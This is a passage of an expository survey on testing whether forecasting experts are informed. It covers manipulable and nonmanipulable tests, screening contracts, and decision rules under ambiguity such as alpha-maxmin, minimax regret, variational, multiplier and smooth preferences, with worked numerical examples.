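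The contract works only if a late fine matters as much to the expert as an early one. Suppose the reward is 0.1 and the expert discounts the future by 1% per period. An uninformed expert can submit the theory that each swan is white with probability 0.99. No fine can fall due before the 300th swan, when a fine of 1 has a discounted value of only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the expert is sure to gain. To prevent this, the tester would have to raise the fine by about 1% per period, to roughly 23,000 by period 1,000. She can't set a deadline either, because if she stopped after 299 swans, the same theory would carry no risk of a fine.

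She also needs the theory's forecasts for the entire future, because *m* depends on the probability that a nonwhite swan will ever appear. The contract therefore falls outside the theorem that ignorant experts can pass any test based only on forecasts up to the present.

### Catching ignorant experts on more paths

The contract deters pessimists, but experts who sign it rarely pay the fine. If swans are white half the time, the expert who submitted the theory with a probability of 0.99 pays the fine with probability 0.5²⁹⁹, or about one in 10⁹⁰. Any uninformed expert with a single probability distribution over paths, however baseless, would sign and report that distribution. An expert who considers a finite set of distributions would also sign, since some *m* is large enough for all of them.

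Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg proved in 2006 that a test can fail ignorant experts on many more paths. Their test passes an expert who reports the true process, but any random plan is certain to fail on uncountably many paths. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. As a result, the tester may be unable to work out the verdict even in a simple case. For example, if a theory gives red and black equal chances in every period, and the data are black in every third period and red otherwise, no calculation can show whether the theory passes.

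Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, removed this assumption with an explicit construction, the global category test. It starts from a numbered list of paths such that every finite record is the beginning of some path on the list. The paths that are red from some point on would do. A version that rejects theories in finite time amounts to the swan contract applied to every path on the list:

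- For path number *i*, the tester finds a number of periods after which the theory gives a probability of at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ⁱ⁾ to the data following the path for that long and departing from it later.
- She rejects the theory if this happens for any path on the list.

The probabilities add up to at most 2⁻ᵏ, so with *k* = 5 an honest informed expert fails at most about 3% of the time. An ignorant expert always risks failing, because whatever the data so far, some path on the list continues them. If the data follow that path for long enough before departing from it, almost every theory the expert might have submitted fails. In the full test, the tester rejects a theory only if it fails at every level *k*. The true theory then passes with probability one, but the tester may need infinite data to reach a verdict.

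Olszewski and Sandroni proved that any random plan is certain to fail on a topologically large set of paths. The paths outside this set form a "first-category" set, meaning they can be divided into a numbered list of sets such that, for each set, any record can be continued for finitely many periods so that the path can no longer belong to that set. A topologically large set can still be very improbable. For example, if the theory gives each colour an equal chance in every period, the paths on which it fails form a large set that has probability zero under the theory itself.

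They did not claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail their test, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth. They also pointed out that if a test rarely fails honest experts, then for any finite set of processes, an ignorant expert can be likely to pass whichever process in the set is the true one. Under the global category test, an ignorant expert could therefore fail in any region of the future, which is not the case under the swan contract, but the test still deters such experts mainly because they are pessimistic.

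The tester might instead draw a test at random and keep the result secret. This also fails to turn uninformed experts away if all the tests in the draw use only the forecasts actually made. Almost any single test could reject an uninformed expert on a large set of paths, but the expert has a random plan that, on every given path, is likely to pass the test drawn. Because the expert knows the odds of the draw, it adds only risk, not Knightian uncertainty, and a pessimistic expert still accepts the contract.

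### Limiting the theories

A tester with some knowledge of the process can refuse to consider certain theories. Suppose she knows that someone draws balls with replacement from an urn of red and black balls, so red has the same probability *p* in every draw. She requires the expert to state *p*, and compares this theory with the rule that gives red a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*t* + 2) after *k* reds in *t* draws. Someone who considered every *p* equally likely would use this rule. The expert passes if the stated *p* gave the observed draws a higher probability than the rule did.

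The rule gives every number of reds in 100 draws, from 0 to 100, the same probability, 1/101. The theory *p* = 1/2 beats the rule if 40 to 60 of the draws are red.

| Number of draws | Chance that *p* = 1/2 passes if it is true | Average chance over all values of *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.5% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 3% |

An ignorant expert can't improve on the last column by stating another *p* or by choosing one at random. The expert's chance of passing, averaged over all urns, is at most about 21% after 100 draws, so for at least one urn it is no higher than that.

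Without the restriction, the expert could copy the benchmark rule, forbid one record at random and pass almost every time. The tester now refuses such a theory because its forecasts change with the data. Pomatto turned this idea into a general condition. Let the distance between two processes be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, so that it lies between 0 and 1. A tester can reliably pass informed experts and threaten every ignorant one, by a verdict in finite time, exactly when some average of the permitted processes has a distance arbitrarily close to 1 from each of them. (The average may include limits of permitted processes, and she may need a different average for each level of reliability.)

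The average then serves as the benchmark. If a permitted theory *P* is true, it almost always beats the benchmark after enough observations. If the benchmark were true, *P* would almost always lose. This holds for every permitted theory, so a theory chosen at random would almost always lose too. Because the benchmark is an average of permitted processes, the ignorant expert must do at least as badly under one of them as under the average.

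Pomatto also proved that no other kind of test is better. For any set of permitted processes, number of observations and required chance of passing informed experts, some comparison with an average of this kind minimizes the ignorant expert's guaranteed chance of passing.

His condition covers Markov processes, in which the probabilities for the next outcome depend only on the present one. But a larger set of permitted processes isn't always worse for the tester. If she also permits experts to be unsure of *p*, the benchmark rule becomes a permitted theory, and an ignorant expert can submit it. Yet a much larger set can be testable again, because it includes more processes that an expert who is guessing would fail to anticipate.

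In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (2010), Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues studied a large set of this kind, which includes the standard processes used in statistics. Their expert must name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. Suppose, for example, that someone may replace the urn once. An informed expert knows when, so he can name a later date and use the draws from the new urn. An ignorant expert has to fear that the replacement will come after whatever date he names. Al-Najjar and colleagues proved that informed experts pass their test and that an ignorant one can't manipulate it.

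All of these tests require the true process to be among those the tester permits. If it is not, she turns away an informed expert without considering what the expert says. A tester who knows nothing has no basis for choosing which processes to permit.

Stewart relaxes a different requirement. His tester has prior beliefs about the process and accepts that an informed expert may fail, as long as this is unlikely on average under those beliefs. Effective tests then generally exist, though the tester gives up the guarantee that an informed expert will pass under every process, including those she considers very unlikely. This makes sense if she trusts her beliefs, but a tester who faces Knightian uncertainty has no such beliefs to rely on.

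### Opinions that data can bring together

Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, considered a larger set of theories than the previous models did. Savage's axioms allow probabilities that are only finitely additive, meaning that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events need not add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Someone whose probabilities are only finitely additive can be certain that a nonwhite swan will appear, but assign zero probability to one appearing by any particular date.

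The swan contract fails for an expert with this opinion. However large the tester makes *m*, the expert is still certain that the first nonwhite swan will come later, so an honest expert expects to pay the fine. The problem doesn't arise in Olszewski and Sandroni's model because each theory is a rule for one-step forecasts, and such a rule determines an ordinary, countably additive probability distribution.

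Pomatto and his co-authors connected the problem to a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If two people have countably additive opinions, and the second gives probability zero to every event that the first does, then the second expects their forecasts to become nearly the same as data accumulate. Only some finitely additive opinions have this merging property. An ignorant expert who may submit any opinion that satisfies Savage's axioms can manipulate every finite-time test that rarely fails honest experts. But there is a test that no ignorant expert can manipulate if the tester accepts only opinions with the merging property.

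In that test, the tester fixes one path in advance, such as all white swans. Savage's axioms require the expert's opinion to be a finely divisible probability. Together with the merging property, this means that the probability it assigns to long enough initial stretches of the path must be below ε. The tester rejects the opinion if the data match such a stretch. An expert who draws an opinion at random from a finite list is certain to fail if the data match the path for long enough to reject every opinion on the list.

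This result is less restrictive in practice than it sounds, because all the ordinary probability models used in statistics are countably additive. But it shows that the swan contract relies on an assumption that Savage's axioms don't contain.

### Comparing several experts

A tester who can't judge one expert's forecasts against every possible process may be able to judge them against another expert's. In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008), a tester knows that one of two experts is informed, but not which one. For each expert, she multiplies the probabilities that the expert gave to the outcomes that occurred, and she picks the expert with the larger product.

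Suppose that the chance of rain is either 90% or 10% each day, that the informed expert knows which, and that the ignorant one always says 50%. Each expert's product multiplies the probabilities they gave to the weather that occurred. The ratio of the informed expert's product to the ignorant one's is multiplied by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 on a day when the likelier weather occurs, and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 on a day when it doesn't. After 20 days, 18 of them with the likelier weather, the informed expert's product is about 1,570 times the ignorant one's.

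A cleverer strategy would not let the ignorant expert reliably beat the informed one in this comparison. The ratio of the ignorant expert's product to the informed expert's does not grow on average from one day to the next, whatever the ignorant expert forecasts. In the example, the ratio is multiplied each day by 0.5/0.9 with probability 0.9 and by 0.5/0.1 with probability 0.1, so the average factor is exactly 1. Since the ratio starts at 1, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The ignorant expert can stay close to the informed one only by making nearly the same forecasts on all but a limited number of days, in which case picking the wrong expert does little harm.

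Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed that the test reaches any desired reliability in a fixed number of periods, without prior knowledge of the process. They also explained why it escapes the impossibility results. Against a single expert, Nature gains nothing by choosing the process at random. But a second expert who knows which process Nature drew can do better than one who knows only the odds, just as the informed weather forecaster does better than one who always forecasts 50%.

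However, this test still picks a winner when both experts are ignorant. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) proposed a test that can fail every expert. Their cross-calibration test groups days by the combination of forecasts the experts gave. For example, one group contains the days on which one expert gave a 40% chance of rising unemployment and another gave 30%. Unemployment can't rise on both 40% and 30% of those days, so if this disagreement keeps recurring, at least one expert fails.

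Experts taking the test forecast narrow ranges of probability. An informed expert passes with probability one, whatever the others do. When an informed expert is present, an ignorant expert is certain to fail with any strategy, unless the true process belongs to a topologically small set. To pass, the ignorant expert would need to agree closely with the informed one on all but finitely many days.

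When no informed expert is present, a stricter version of the test prevents two ignorant experts from both passing, except on a topologically small set of paths. However, it can fail an informed expert. This can happen when the true probability is always slightly below the boundary between two ranges and approaches it quickly, because the observed frequency then converges to the boundary itself, which counts as part of the higher range. This guarantee also requires the experts to randomise independently. If they can coordinate their random choices, they can act as a single expert and pass together.

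Competition between experts can also support a screening contract. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (2019) describes one whose payments depend on several experts' forecasts and on the outcome. Informed experts accept and have an incentive to report the true odds, while uncertainty-averse ignorant experts refuse because they don't know how much their rivals know. Their pessimism is natural here, since an ignorant expert can fear a well-informed competitor without imagining that Nature is hostile.

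Experts are harder to compare when they make decisions instead of forecasts. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) considers a government that chooses one of *n* options in each period and an opposition that recommends one. The public sees the benefit from the government's choice but never learns what the other options would have produced. One side has all the other's information and more, and both care only about being judged better informed.

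If the government and the opposition choose at the same time, the public can use a score to identify the better-informed side in the long run. When both pick the same option, the public adds its benefit to the government's score. When they differ, it subtracts the benefit of the government's choice divided by *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of options. The government wins if its long-run average is zero or higher. Without any information, the opposition can keep the expected score at zero by choosing each option with equal probability. If both sides know all the benefits, the government can guarantee zero by choosing each option with a probability inversely proportional to its benefit. Equally informed sides therefore draw, and otherwise the side that knows more about which option is best wins.

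But the score encourages bad government. If everyone knows that one of two options yields 9 and the other yields 1, the government picks the better one only 10% of the time, because the opposition could otherwise predict its choice. The average benefit is therefore 1.8 instead of 9. Babichenko proved that with two options, no test that averages scores can both identify the better-informed side and always secure more than half of the benefit the government could have achieved, while choosing by coin toss already secures half.

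No such test works in general if one side sees the other's choice before making its own. One exception is when the government chooses between a risky project and a safe option with a known benefit, where a test works if the opposition speaks first. If the government moves first and rejects the project, the opposition may know that this was a mistake, but nobody will see what the project would have yielded.

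### Experts who can learn

Even with one expert and one outcome, the tester can separate informed from ignorant experts if there is a gap in the possible probabilities. Suppose an event has a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3, and an informed expert knows which. The tester pays the expert 250 to name the outcome that will not occur, with a fine of 600 for being wrong. An informed expert is wrong a third of the time and expects to gain 50. An ignorant expert who tosses a coin is wrong half the time and expects to lose 50. Moshe Babaioff and colleagues proved that monetary contracts can separate informed from ignorant experts exactly when the set of possible distributions isn't convex. The set in this example isn't convex because it omits 1/2, the average of the two probabilities.

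Real experts seldom know so much before they start work. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, define expertise as the ability to acquire information. They cite evidence from geopolitical forecasting tournaments, where people who revised their predictions more often were no more accurate than others at first but became more accurate over time. In their model, an expert starts with beliefs about which model is true and can pay to learn more after signing the contract. An uninformed expert can hold the same beliefs but can't learn.

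This seems to make the tester's task harder, because an expert who considers both models equally likely gives the event a probability of 1/2, which removes the gap. If nobody could learn, any contract that every expert accepts would also attract the uninformed one, but this need not hold when experts can learn. Suppose the models again give the event probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, the reward is 280 and the fine is 600. An expert can pay 20 for a signal that identifies the right model three-quarters of the time.

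An expert who buys the signal names the outcome that is less likely under the model it indicates. The chance of paying the fine is

3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12,

so the expected payoff is 280 − 250 − 20 = 10. This is the same whichever model is true, so every expert can expect at least 10, whatever they believed at the start. An expert who is already sure of the model can skip the signal and expect 80. The uninformed expert can do no better in the worst case than toss a coin, which is worth 280 − 300 = −20, and so refuses.

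Whitmeyer and Zhang proved a general theorem. Let α be the highest chance of paying the fine that any expert can face before learning, if each names the outcome they consider least likely. In the example, α is 1/2. Suppose that every expert whose chance is close to α can buy information that lowers it by at least ε, at a cost of at most *K*. Then the tester can choose any fine *d* above *K*/ε and set the reward *u* slightly below *d*α. The pessimist who can't learn turns the contract down, because the best payoff he can guarantee himself, *u* − *d*α, is negative. The experts near α still accept, because the information is worth at least *d*ε to them, which is more than it costs.

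A large fine helps the tester here because it raises the benefit of learning without raising the cost. In the example, the signal lowers the chance of a fine by 1/12, from 1/2 to 5/12. With a fine of 600, the signal saves the expert 50 on average and is well worth buying for 20. With a fine of 200, it would save only about 17, and an expert who started with even odds would not buy it.

The theorem still requires a gap in the probabilities that the models assign to the event. If a third model gave the event a probability of exactly 1/2, an expert who was almost certain of that model would learn almost nothing from any signal. That expert would expect a payoff of about −20 and refuse the contract, just like the uninformed expert.

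The contract doesn't turn away every expert who can't learn. An uninformed expert who gives the event a probability of 40% expects 280 − 240 = 40 and signs. Uninformed experts refuse only if they put the probability between 7/15 and 8/15 or judge by the worst model. Whitmeyer and Zhang proved that no contract can deter uninformed experts whatever they believe and still attract experts who can learn. An uninformed expert could hold any belief that an expert who can learn might have, before or after learning. If none of these beliefs made the contract worth signing, it wouldn't be worth signing in order to learn either.

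The tester can deter an uninformed expert even if he is able to learn a little. If he can lower his chance of a fine by at most γ, where γ is small enough and below ε, a fine above *K*/(ε − γ) still deters him. But the tester has to know limits on what information costs and how much it helps. Under any fixed contract, a high enough cost would make learning pointless, and the contract would then either lose some experts or attract the uninformed one as well.

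A tester may care more about the evidence than about who provides it. *Brave New Data* (2026) studies how to pay an expert who has private knowledge and chooses where to search and how hard. In the best contracts, the bonus for a discovery doesn't depend on what the expert initially reports. Payments can never be negative, which rules out the fines that Whitmeyer and Zhang's tester needs to keep out people who can't learn.

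## Alternatives to the strict worst case

Most of the contracts that deter ignorant experts do so because those experts consider only the worst path. Decision theorists have developed several less extreme rules for choosing without known probabilities. Like the worst-case rule, most of these start from a set of possible distributions, but they consider more than the least favourable one.

The one-draw contract with two colours, a reward of 2 and a penalty of 3 illustrates the differences. For an expert who knows nothing about the urn, naming a colour yields 2 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, refusing yields 0, and choosing the colour by coin toss yields 0.5 on average whichever ball comes out.

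### Weighing the best case against the worst

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that an agent should look at the best case as well as the worst. In the modern version, alpha-maxmin, the agent ranks each act by

α × (lowest expected utility over *C*) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility over *C*),

where *C* is the set of priors and α, a number between 0 and 1, measures pessimism. With α = 1 this is the worst-case rule.

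Naming a colour is worth α × (−1) + (1 − α) × 2 = 2 − 3α, so the expert will sign and name a colour if α is below 2/3. The coin toss is worth 0.5 for every α, because its expected payoff is the same in every urn, so an expert with α below 1/2 would rather name a colour than toss the coin.

*Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) uses the rule because it requires only a set of distributions, with no prior or penalty attached to them. The meaning of α is less clear. According to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), Thomas Strat read it as the agent's subjective probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly. But an expert with α = 0.8 would then assign 80% probability to an all-red urn when considering naming red, and to an all-black urn when considering naming black.

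The formula above has also been difficult to derive from axioms. Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci kept Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence but dropped uncertainty aversion, and obtained a version in which α may differ from one act to another. They proposed a further axiom to make α constant, but Gilboa and Marinacci report that with finitely many states this axiom permits only α = 0 or α = 1. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) cites newer axiomatic foundations, including one Lorenz Hartmann published in 2023.

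Ravanelli and Svindland (2017), in *Ambiguity sensitive preferences in Ellsberg Frameworks*, proved that when only two states have unknown probabilities, as with two colours, an agent with α above 1/2 behaves exactly like a worst-case agent with a smaller set of priors. For example, an ignorant expert with α = 0.8 makes the same choices as a worst-case expert who is sure that between 20% and 80% of the balls are red, and both value a named colour at −0.4.

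With three colours in unknown proportions, the equivalence fails and α becomes harder to interpret. A bet that pays 1 if a particular colour is drawn is worth 1 − α, and so is a bet that pays 1 if either of two colours is drawn. An agent with α = 1/2 therefore seeks ambiguity in one choice, preferring the one-colour bet to a known 1/3 chance of winning 1, and avoids it in another, preferring a known 2/3 chance to the two-colour bet.

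### Minimax regret

The regret of an option in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus the option's own payoff. Under minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951 when he reviewed Wald's book, the agent chooses the option *f* that minimises

max over states *s* of [max over available options *g* of *u*(*g*(*s*)) − *u*(*f*(*s*))].

Whichever ball comes out, naming the other colour would have earned 2, so refusing has a regret of 2 in both states. Naming a colour has a regret of 0 or 3, and tossing a coin to choose the colour has an expected regret of 1.5 in both states. To minimise the maximum regret, the expert signs and tosses the coin, or refuses if no coin is available.

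Minimax regret is meant to leave out losses that the agent can't avoid. Suppose a flood would cost a farmer 100 whatever she planted, and a dry year would let her earn 10 from wheat or 1 from barley. The worst-case rule ranks the crops equally, because the flood is the worst case for both. Planting barley has a regret of 9 in a dry year, and planting wheat has no regret in either case, so minimax regret favours wheat.

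Minimax regret satisfies a version of full independence. If the agent mixes every available option with the same act in the same proportion, all the regrets shrink by the same factor and the choice stays the same. But the rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option shouldn't reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose the tester only lets the expert name red or refuse, and there is no coin. The largest regret is 1 for naming red, which occurs if the ball is red, and 2 for refusing, which occurs if the ball is black, so the expert names red. If the tester also lets the expert name black, the expert switches to refusing.

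### Leaving some options unranked

Truman Bewley kept full independence and gave up the assumption that the agent can compare any two acts. In his model,

*f* ≻ *g* if and only if *E*(*f*, *P*) > *E*(*g*, *P*) for every *P* in *C*.

In Bewley's model, the agent can still rank lotteries with known odds, so when it can't rank two options, the only reason is that it doesn't know the probabilities. To predict a choice when the better option depends on the distribution, Bewley added a status quo rule: the agent keeps the default option unless another is better under every distribution.

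Naming red is better than refusing if less than two-thirds of the balls are red, and worse if more than two-thirds are. The expert therefore can't rank the two, and refuses because that is the status quo. The coin toss is better than refusing whatever the share of red balls, so an expert who has a coin signs.

Bewley's rule may help the expert carry out the plan. Suppose the coin lands heads and the expert can still withdraw. If the plan has become the new status quo, the expert names red, because refusing is not better in every urn. If refusing is still the status quo, the expert withdraws. Two experts with identical information can therefore make opposite choices only because they started from a different status quo. Gilboa and Marinacci think the rule may describe organisations quite well, but note that many people consider it less than rational.

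### Penalties for implausible distributions

Under the worst-case rule, a distribution either counts fully or doesn't count at all. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini replaced this sharp boundary with a penalty. An agent with variational preferences ranks acts by

*V*(*f*) = min over all *P* of [*E*(*f*, *P*) + *c*(*P*)],

where *c*(*P*) is zero for at least one distribution and larger for distributions the agent takes less seriously. A distribution with a large penalty can determine the value of an act only if the act does very badly under it. The worst-case rule is the special case in which *c* is zero inside the set of priors and infinite outside it.

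The key axiom is weak certainty independence. Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence requires an agent's ranking of two acts, each mixed with the same constant act, to stay the same when another constant act replaces it or when the proportions change. The weak version requires this only when the constant act is replaced and the proportions stay fixed. Gilboa and Marinacci explain that a mixture consisting almost entirely of a constant act involves very little uncertainty, so an agent may well rank two such mixtures differently from the original acts.

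Suppose the penalty is 4*t*², where *t* is the distance between the probability of red and 1/2. Naming red is then worth the minimum of 0.5 − 3*t* + 4*t*², which is about −0.06 at *t* = 3/8, so the expert refuses to name a colour. If the tester divides both the reward and the penalty *d* by ten, naming red is worth the minimum of 0.05 − 0.3*t* + 4*t*², or about 0.04, and the expert signs. A worst-case expert would make the same decision at both scales. This answers the complaint that people with the same information may reasonably be more cautious when more is at stake.

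### Multiplier preferences

The best-known variational preferences come from macroeconomics. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, studied economies in which households and policy makers know that their models are only approximations. Such an agent has one reference model *Q* and ranks acts by

*V*(*f*) = min over all *P* of [*E*(*f*, *P*) + λ*R*(*P*‖*Q*)].

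Here *R*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*s*) log(*P*(*s*)/*Q*(*s*)) is the relative entropy, a measure of how far *P* departs from *Q*, and λ is a positive number. A low λ puts only a small penalty on departures, so it represents a strong fear that *Q* is wrong. As λ grows, the agent comes closer to maximizing ordinary expected utility under *Q*.

The minimum has a simple formula:

*V*(*f*) = −λ log Σ *Q*(*s*) · exp(−*u*(*f*(*s*))/λ).

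With an even reference model and λ = 1, naming red is worth −log[(e¹ + e⁻²)/2], or about −0.36. The distribution that produces this value gives red a probability of about 95%. The coin toss is still worth 0.5.

Tomasz Strzalecki showed that Savage's sure-thing principle is the axiom that singles out multiplier preferences within the variational family. As a result, if the states are the three colours of Ellsberg's urn and the bets pay fixed prizes, an agent with multiplier preferences cannot prefer both A to B and D to C. The agent dislikes uncertainty about states more than known risk within a state, but treats all uncertainty about states alike. Multiplier preferences are therefore better suited to an agent who distrusts a whole model than to one who knows exactly which of its probabilities are reliable.

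### The smooth model

Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005 that the agent should average over the possible distributions instead of minimising. The agent has a second-order prior μ, a probability distribution over the models themselves, and ranks acts by

*V*(*f*) = Σ μ(*P*) · φ(*E*(*f*, *P*)), summed over the models *P*.

If φ is linear, this reduces to ordinary expected utility under the average model. If φ is concave, a fall in expected utility hurts more than an equal rise helps, so the agent dislikes acts whose value depends heavily on which model is right.

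The central assumptions are that the agent maximises expected utility when betting on which model is true, and values all other acts consistently with those bets. These assumptions separate μ, which describes information, from φ, which describes taste, whereas the worst-case rule combines the two in a single set. But they also require the agent to have a prior over models, which an ignorant expert may find as hard to justify as a prior over colours.

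For the contract, take φ(*x*) = −exp(−*x*/ξ), where a lower ξ means more aversion, and let every share of red balls be equally likely. With ξ = 1, naming a colour is as good as a sure utility of 0.15, so the expert signs without needing a coin. Below about ξ = 0.65, the expert would refuse to name a colour. As ξ approaches zero, the value of naming a colour approaches −1, the worst case over all the urns in the support of μ.

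The value of naming a colour depends on how much the models differ, as well as on their average. Suppose the expert instead believes that the urn is either all red or all black, with equal chances. Red still has an average probability of 1/2, but with ξ = 1 the value is now −0.36, because the two models differ as much as possible.

### How the rules treat the coin

The table gives each option's value under the different rules. For minimax regret, lower numbers are better.

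| Rule | Name a colour | Toss the coin | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over all urns | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Alpha-maxmin | 2 − 3α | 0.5 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Bewley, refusing as status quo | not comparable with refusing | better than refusing | status quo |
| Variational, penalty 4*t*² | −0.06 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Multiplier, even reference model, λ = 1 | −0.36 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Smooth, all shares equally likely, ξ = 1 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0 |

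The rules give different answers about naming a colour, but under all of them an expert with a coin signs the contract. If the coin's odds count as known risk, tossing it is better than refusing in every state, and all these rules rank such an option higher. The same reasoning applies to the forbidden-string plan for the falsifiability contract, because that plan has a positive expected payoff on every path. Olszewski and Sandroni's result therefore doesn't depend on the exact form of the expert's pessimism.

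An expert who doubts that tossing a coin protects against ambiguity may treat the toss as one more uncertain part of the state. One example is an expert with multiplier preferences whose reference model treats the coin and the ball as independent, each with even odds. If this expert distrusts the coin's odds as much as the urn's, they value the toss at −0.36, the same as naming a colour. Dominance then no longer applies, because the toss can end in a loss.

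The form of pessimism matters much more for the swan contract, which pays 0.1 for a theory and charges 1 if the first nonwhite swan comes after a long enough run of white ones. If they consider every process, experts refuse the contract when they use Bewley's rule with refusing as the status quo, minimax regret, or alpha-maxmin with α above 0.1. Experts with multiplier preferences sign it, however low their λ.

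To see why, suppose the reference model makes each swan white with probability 1/2, and the expert submits the theory that makes it 0.99. The expert pays the fine only after at least 299 white swans in a row. A distribution that makes such a run certain has relative entropy of at least 299 × log 2, or about 207. For λ = 1, the penalty on this distribution is far larger than the fine, so the contract is worth almost 0.1. A more fearful expert can choose a theory that requires an even longer run. Experts with smooth preferences also sign, because the chance of the fine under each model shrinks to zero as the required run grows.

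### When every model may be wrong

Multiplier preferences allow for an error in a single reference model. An agent may have several models and suspect that none of them is right. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, developed a criterion for this case, with a print version following in 2026. Their agent starts with a set *Q* of structured models, which have some scientific or practical motivation, such as a set of climate models. All other distributions are unstructured models. They have no motivation of their own and serve only to test how much an error in the structured models would hurt. The agent ranks acts by

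*V*(*f*) = min over all *p* of [*E*(*f*, *p*) + min over *q* in *Q* of *c*(*p*, *q*)],

where *c*(*p*, *q*) is zero if *p* and *q* are the same and positive otherwise. The penalty on an unstructured model thus depends on its distance from the nearest structured one. If *c* is λ times the relative entropy, the agent can calculate the multiplier value of the act for each structured model and take the lowest.

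For the expert who has heard that at most 60% of the balls are red, naming red has a worst-case value of 0.2. If the expert thinks the statement could be misleading, naming red is worth −0.52 at λ = 1, so the expert refuses. This expert would be willing to name red only if λ were above roughly 5.

The theory has two preference relations, like the earlier account of objective and subjective rationality. The mental preference ranks one act above another only if the first does at least as well under every structured model, after allowing for errors in that model. The behavioural preference governs actual choices and ranks every pair of acts. The consistency axiom requires the behavioural preference to agree with the mental one wherever the mental one gives a ranking. The caution axiom requires the agent to choose a sure result over an uncertain act unless the mental preference favours the act.

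In the example, the expert's structured models include urns with 10% red balls and urns with 60%. After allowing for errors, naming red is worth 0.93 in the first case and −0.52 in the second. The mental preference therefore doesn't rank naming red against refusing, and caution leads the expert to refuse.

An agent who uses the worst-case rule does not fear misspecification. The agent may be sure that the true process is among the structured models, or may suspect that it isn't and not mind. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved that if the mental preference satisfies certainty independence, the agent maximises the lowest expected utility over the structured models, and unstructured models have no influence. This is why they assume only weak certainty independence.

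Their criterion doesn't cover every kind of error. They assume that the agent is indifferent between two acts if every structured model implies that the acts will almost surely have the same result. With a single structured model, this makes the penalty infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an event the model rules out. Suppose an informed expert has one structured model, which is falsifiable, and submits it under the falsifiability contract. The expert pays the fine only if an event occurs that the model gives probability zero, so under this criterion the contract is worth the full reward, however strongly the expert fears misspecification. Someone who worries that supposedly impossible events will happen needs a different measure of distance, which the theory allows without the indifference assumption.

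Formenti applied the criterion to games that people play repeatedly with incomplete feedback about what others do. He found that a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which players randomise and nobody gains by changing strategy, need not be stable when players fear misspecification. Two actions that are equally good if a player's model of the opponents is exactly right may differ in value once the player allows for errors in the model.

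### Distrusting the models and distrusting their weights

Caution is a strong axiom because it makes the least favourable structured model decisive. Without it, the agent can average over the structured models, as in the smooth model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose a version with two parameters, λ for distrust of each model and ξ for distrust of the prior over models. Since every model may be wrong, they interpret the prior as the probability that a model is the best available approximation, rather than the probability that it is correct.

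The next table shows the value of naming a colour when every share of red balls is equally likely. Trust means an unlimited parameter, and distrust means a parameter of 1.

| | Trusts the prior over urns | Distrusts the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts each urn model | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Distrusts each urn model | −0.16 | −0.36 |

The value of −0.36 is the same as for the multiplier expert with an even reference model. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, proved that the values match for every act whenever the two parameters are equal. A single penalty, with the average of the models as the reference model, then reproduces all the agent's choices. If the parameters differ, no single penalty and reference model can do this.

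Acts differ in how much of their uncertainty comes from disagreement among the models. For the contract, this disagreement accounts for a third of the variance and the draw itself for the other two-thirds, so distrusting the urn models lowers the contract's value to the expert more than distrusting the prior does. For a bet on the average of a thousand draws, nearly all the uncertainty would come from not knowing the urn. Economists often replace the two-parameter criterion with a single multiplier criterion for convenience, but Hashidate's theorem shows that the replacement is exact only if the agent distrusts the urn models and the prior equally.

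### Estimation with a doubtful model

Andrews and colleagues applied these ideas to statistics. In their main example, a researcher wants to estimate the average effect of a treatment in some population, and runs a trial in which each participant has an even chance of receiving the treatment. The researcher's model of the data could be wrong if the participants are not typical of the population, if they recruited their friends, or if staff gave the treatment to the people who needed it most. The approach requires the true effect to be well defined even when the model is wrong.

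Let *Q*ₖ be the distribution of the data that the model predicts when the true parameter is *k*. The researcher chooses the estimator that minimises

max over *k* and over *P* in 𝒫ₖ of [expected loss under *P* − λ*R*(*P*‖*Q*ₖ)].

The set 𝒫ₖ excludes errors that the researcher considers impossible, and the penalty gives the rest less weight the further they are from the model. Andrews and colleagues call this the constrained multiplier criterion, which combines the hard boundary of the worst-case rule with the gradual penalty of multiplier preferences.

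Suppose two teams run the trial and the researcher fully trusts only the first. The combined criterion lets her express complete confidence in the first team while taking the possibility that the second invented all its data less seriously than the possibility that it followed the protocol. With only a hard boundary, she would have to take both possibilities about the second team equally seriously. A penalty alone would not let her express her complete confidence in the first.

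Their main results concern large samples and squared errors. If the researcher puts no restrictions on the possible errors, the best estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator, which she would also use if she trusted the model completely. This is because the penalty has the same effect as replacing the loss *L* by exp(*L*/λ) and then treating the model as correct. The new loss gives more weight to large errors, but it is still symmetric, and the maximum likelihood estimator is best in large samples for any loss of this kind.

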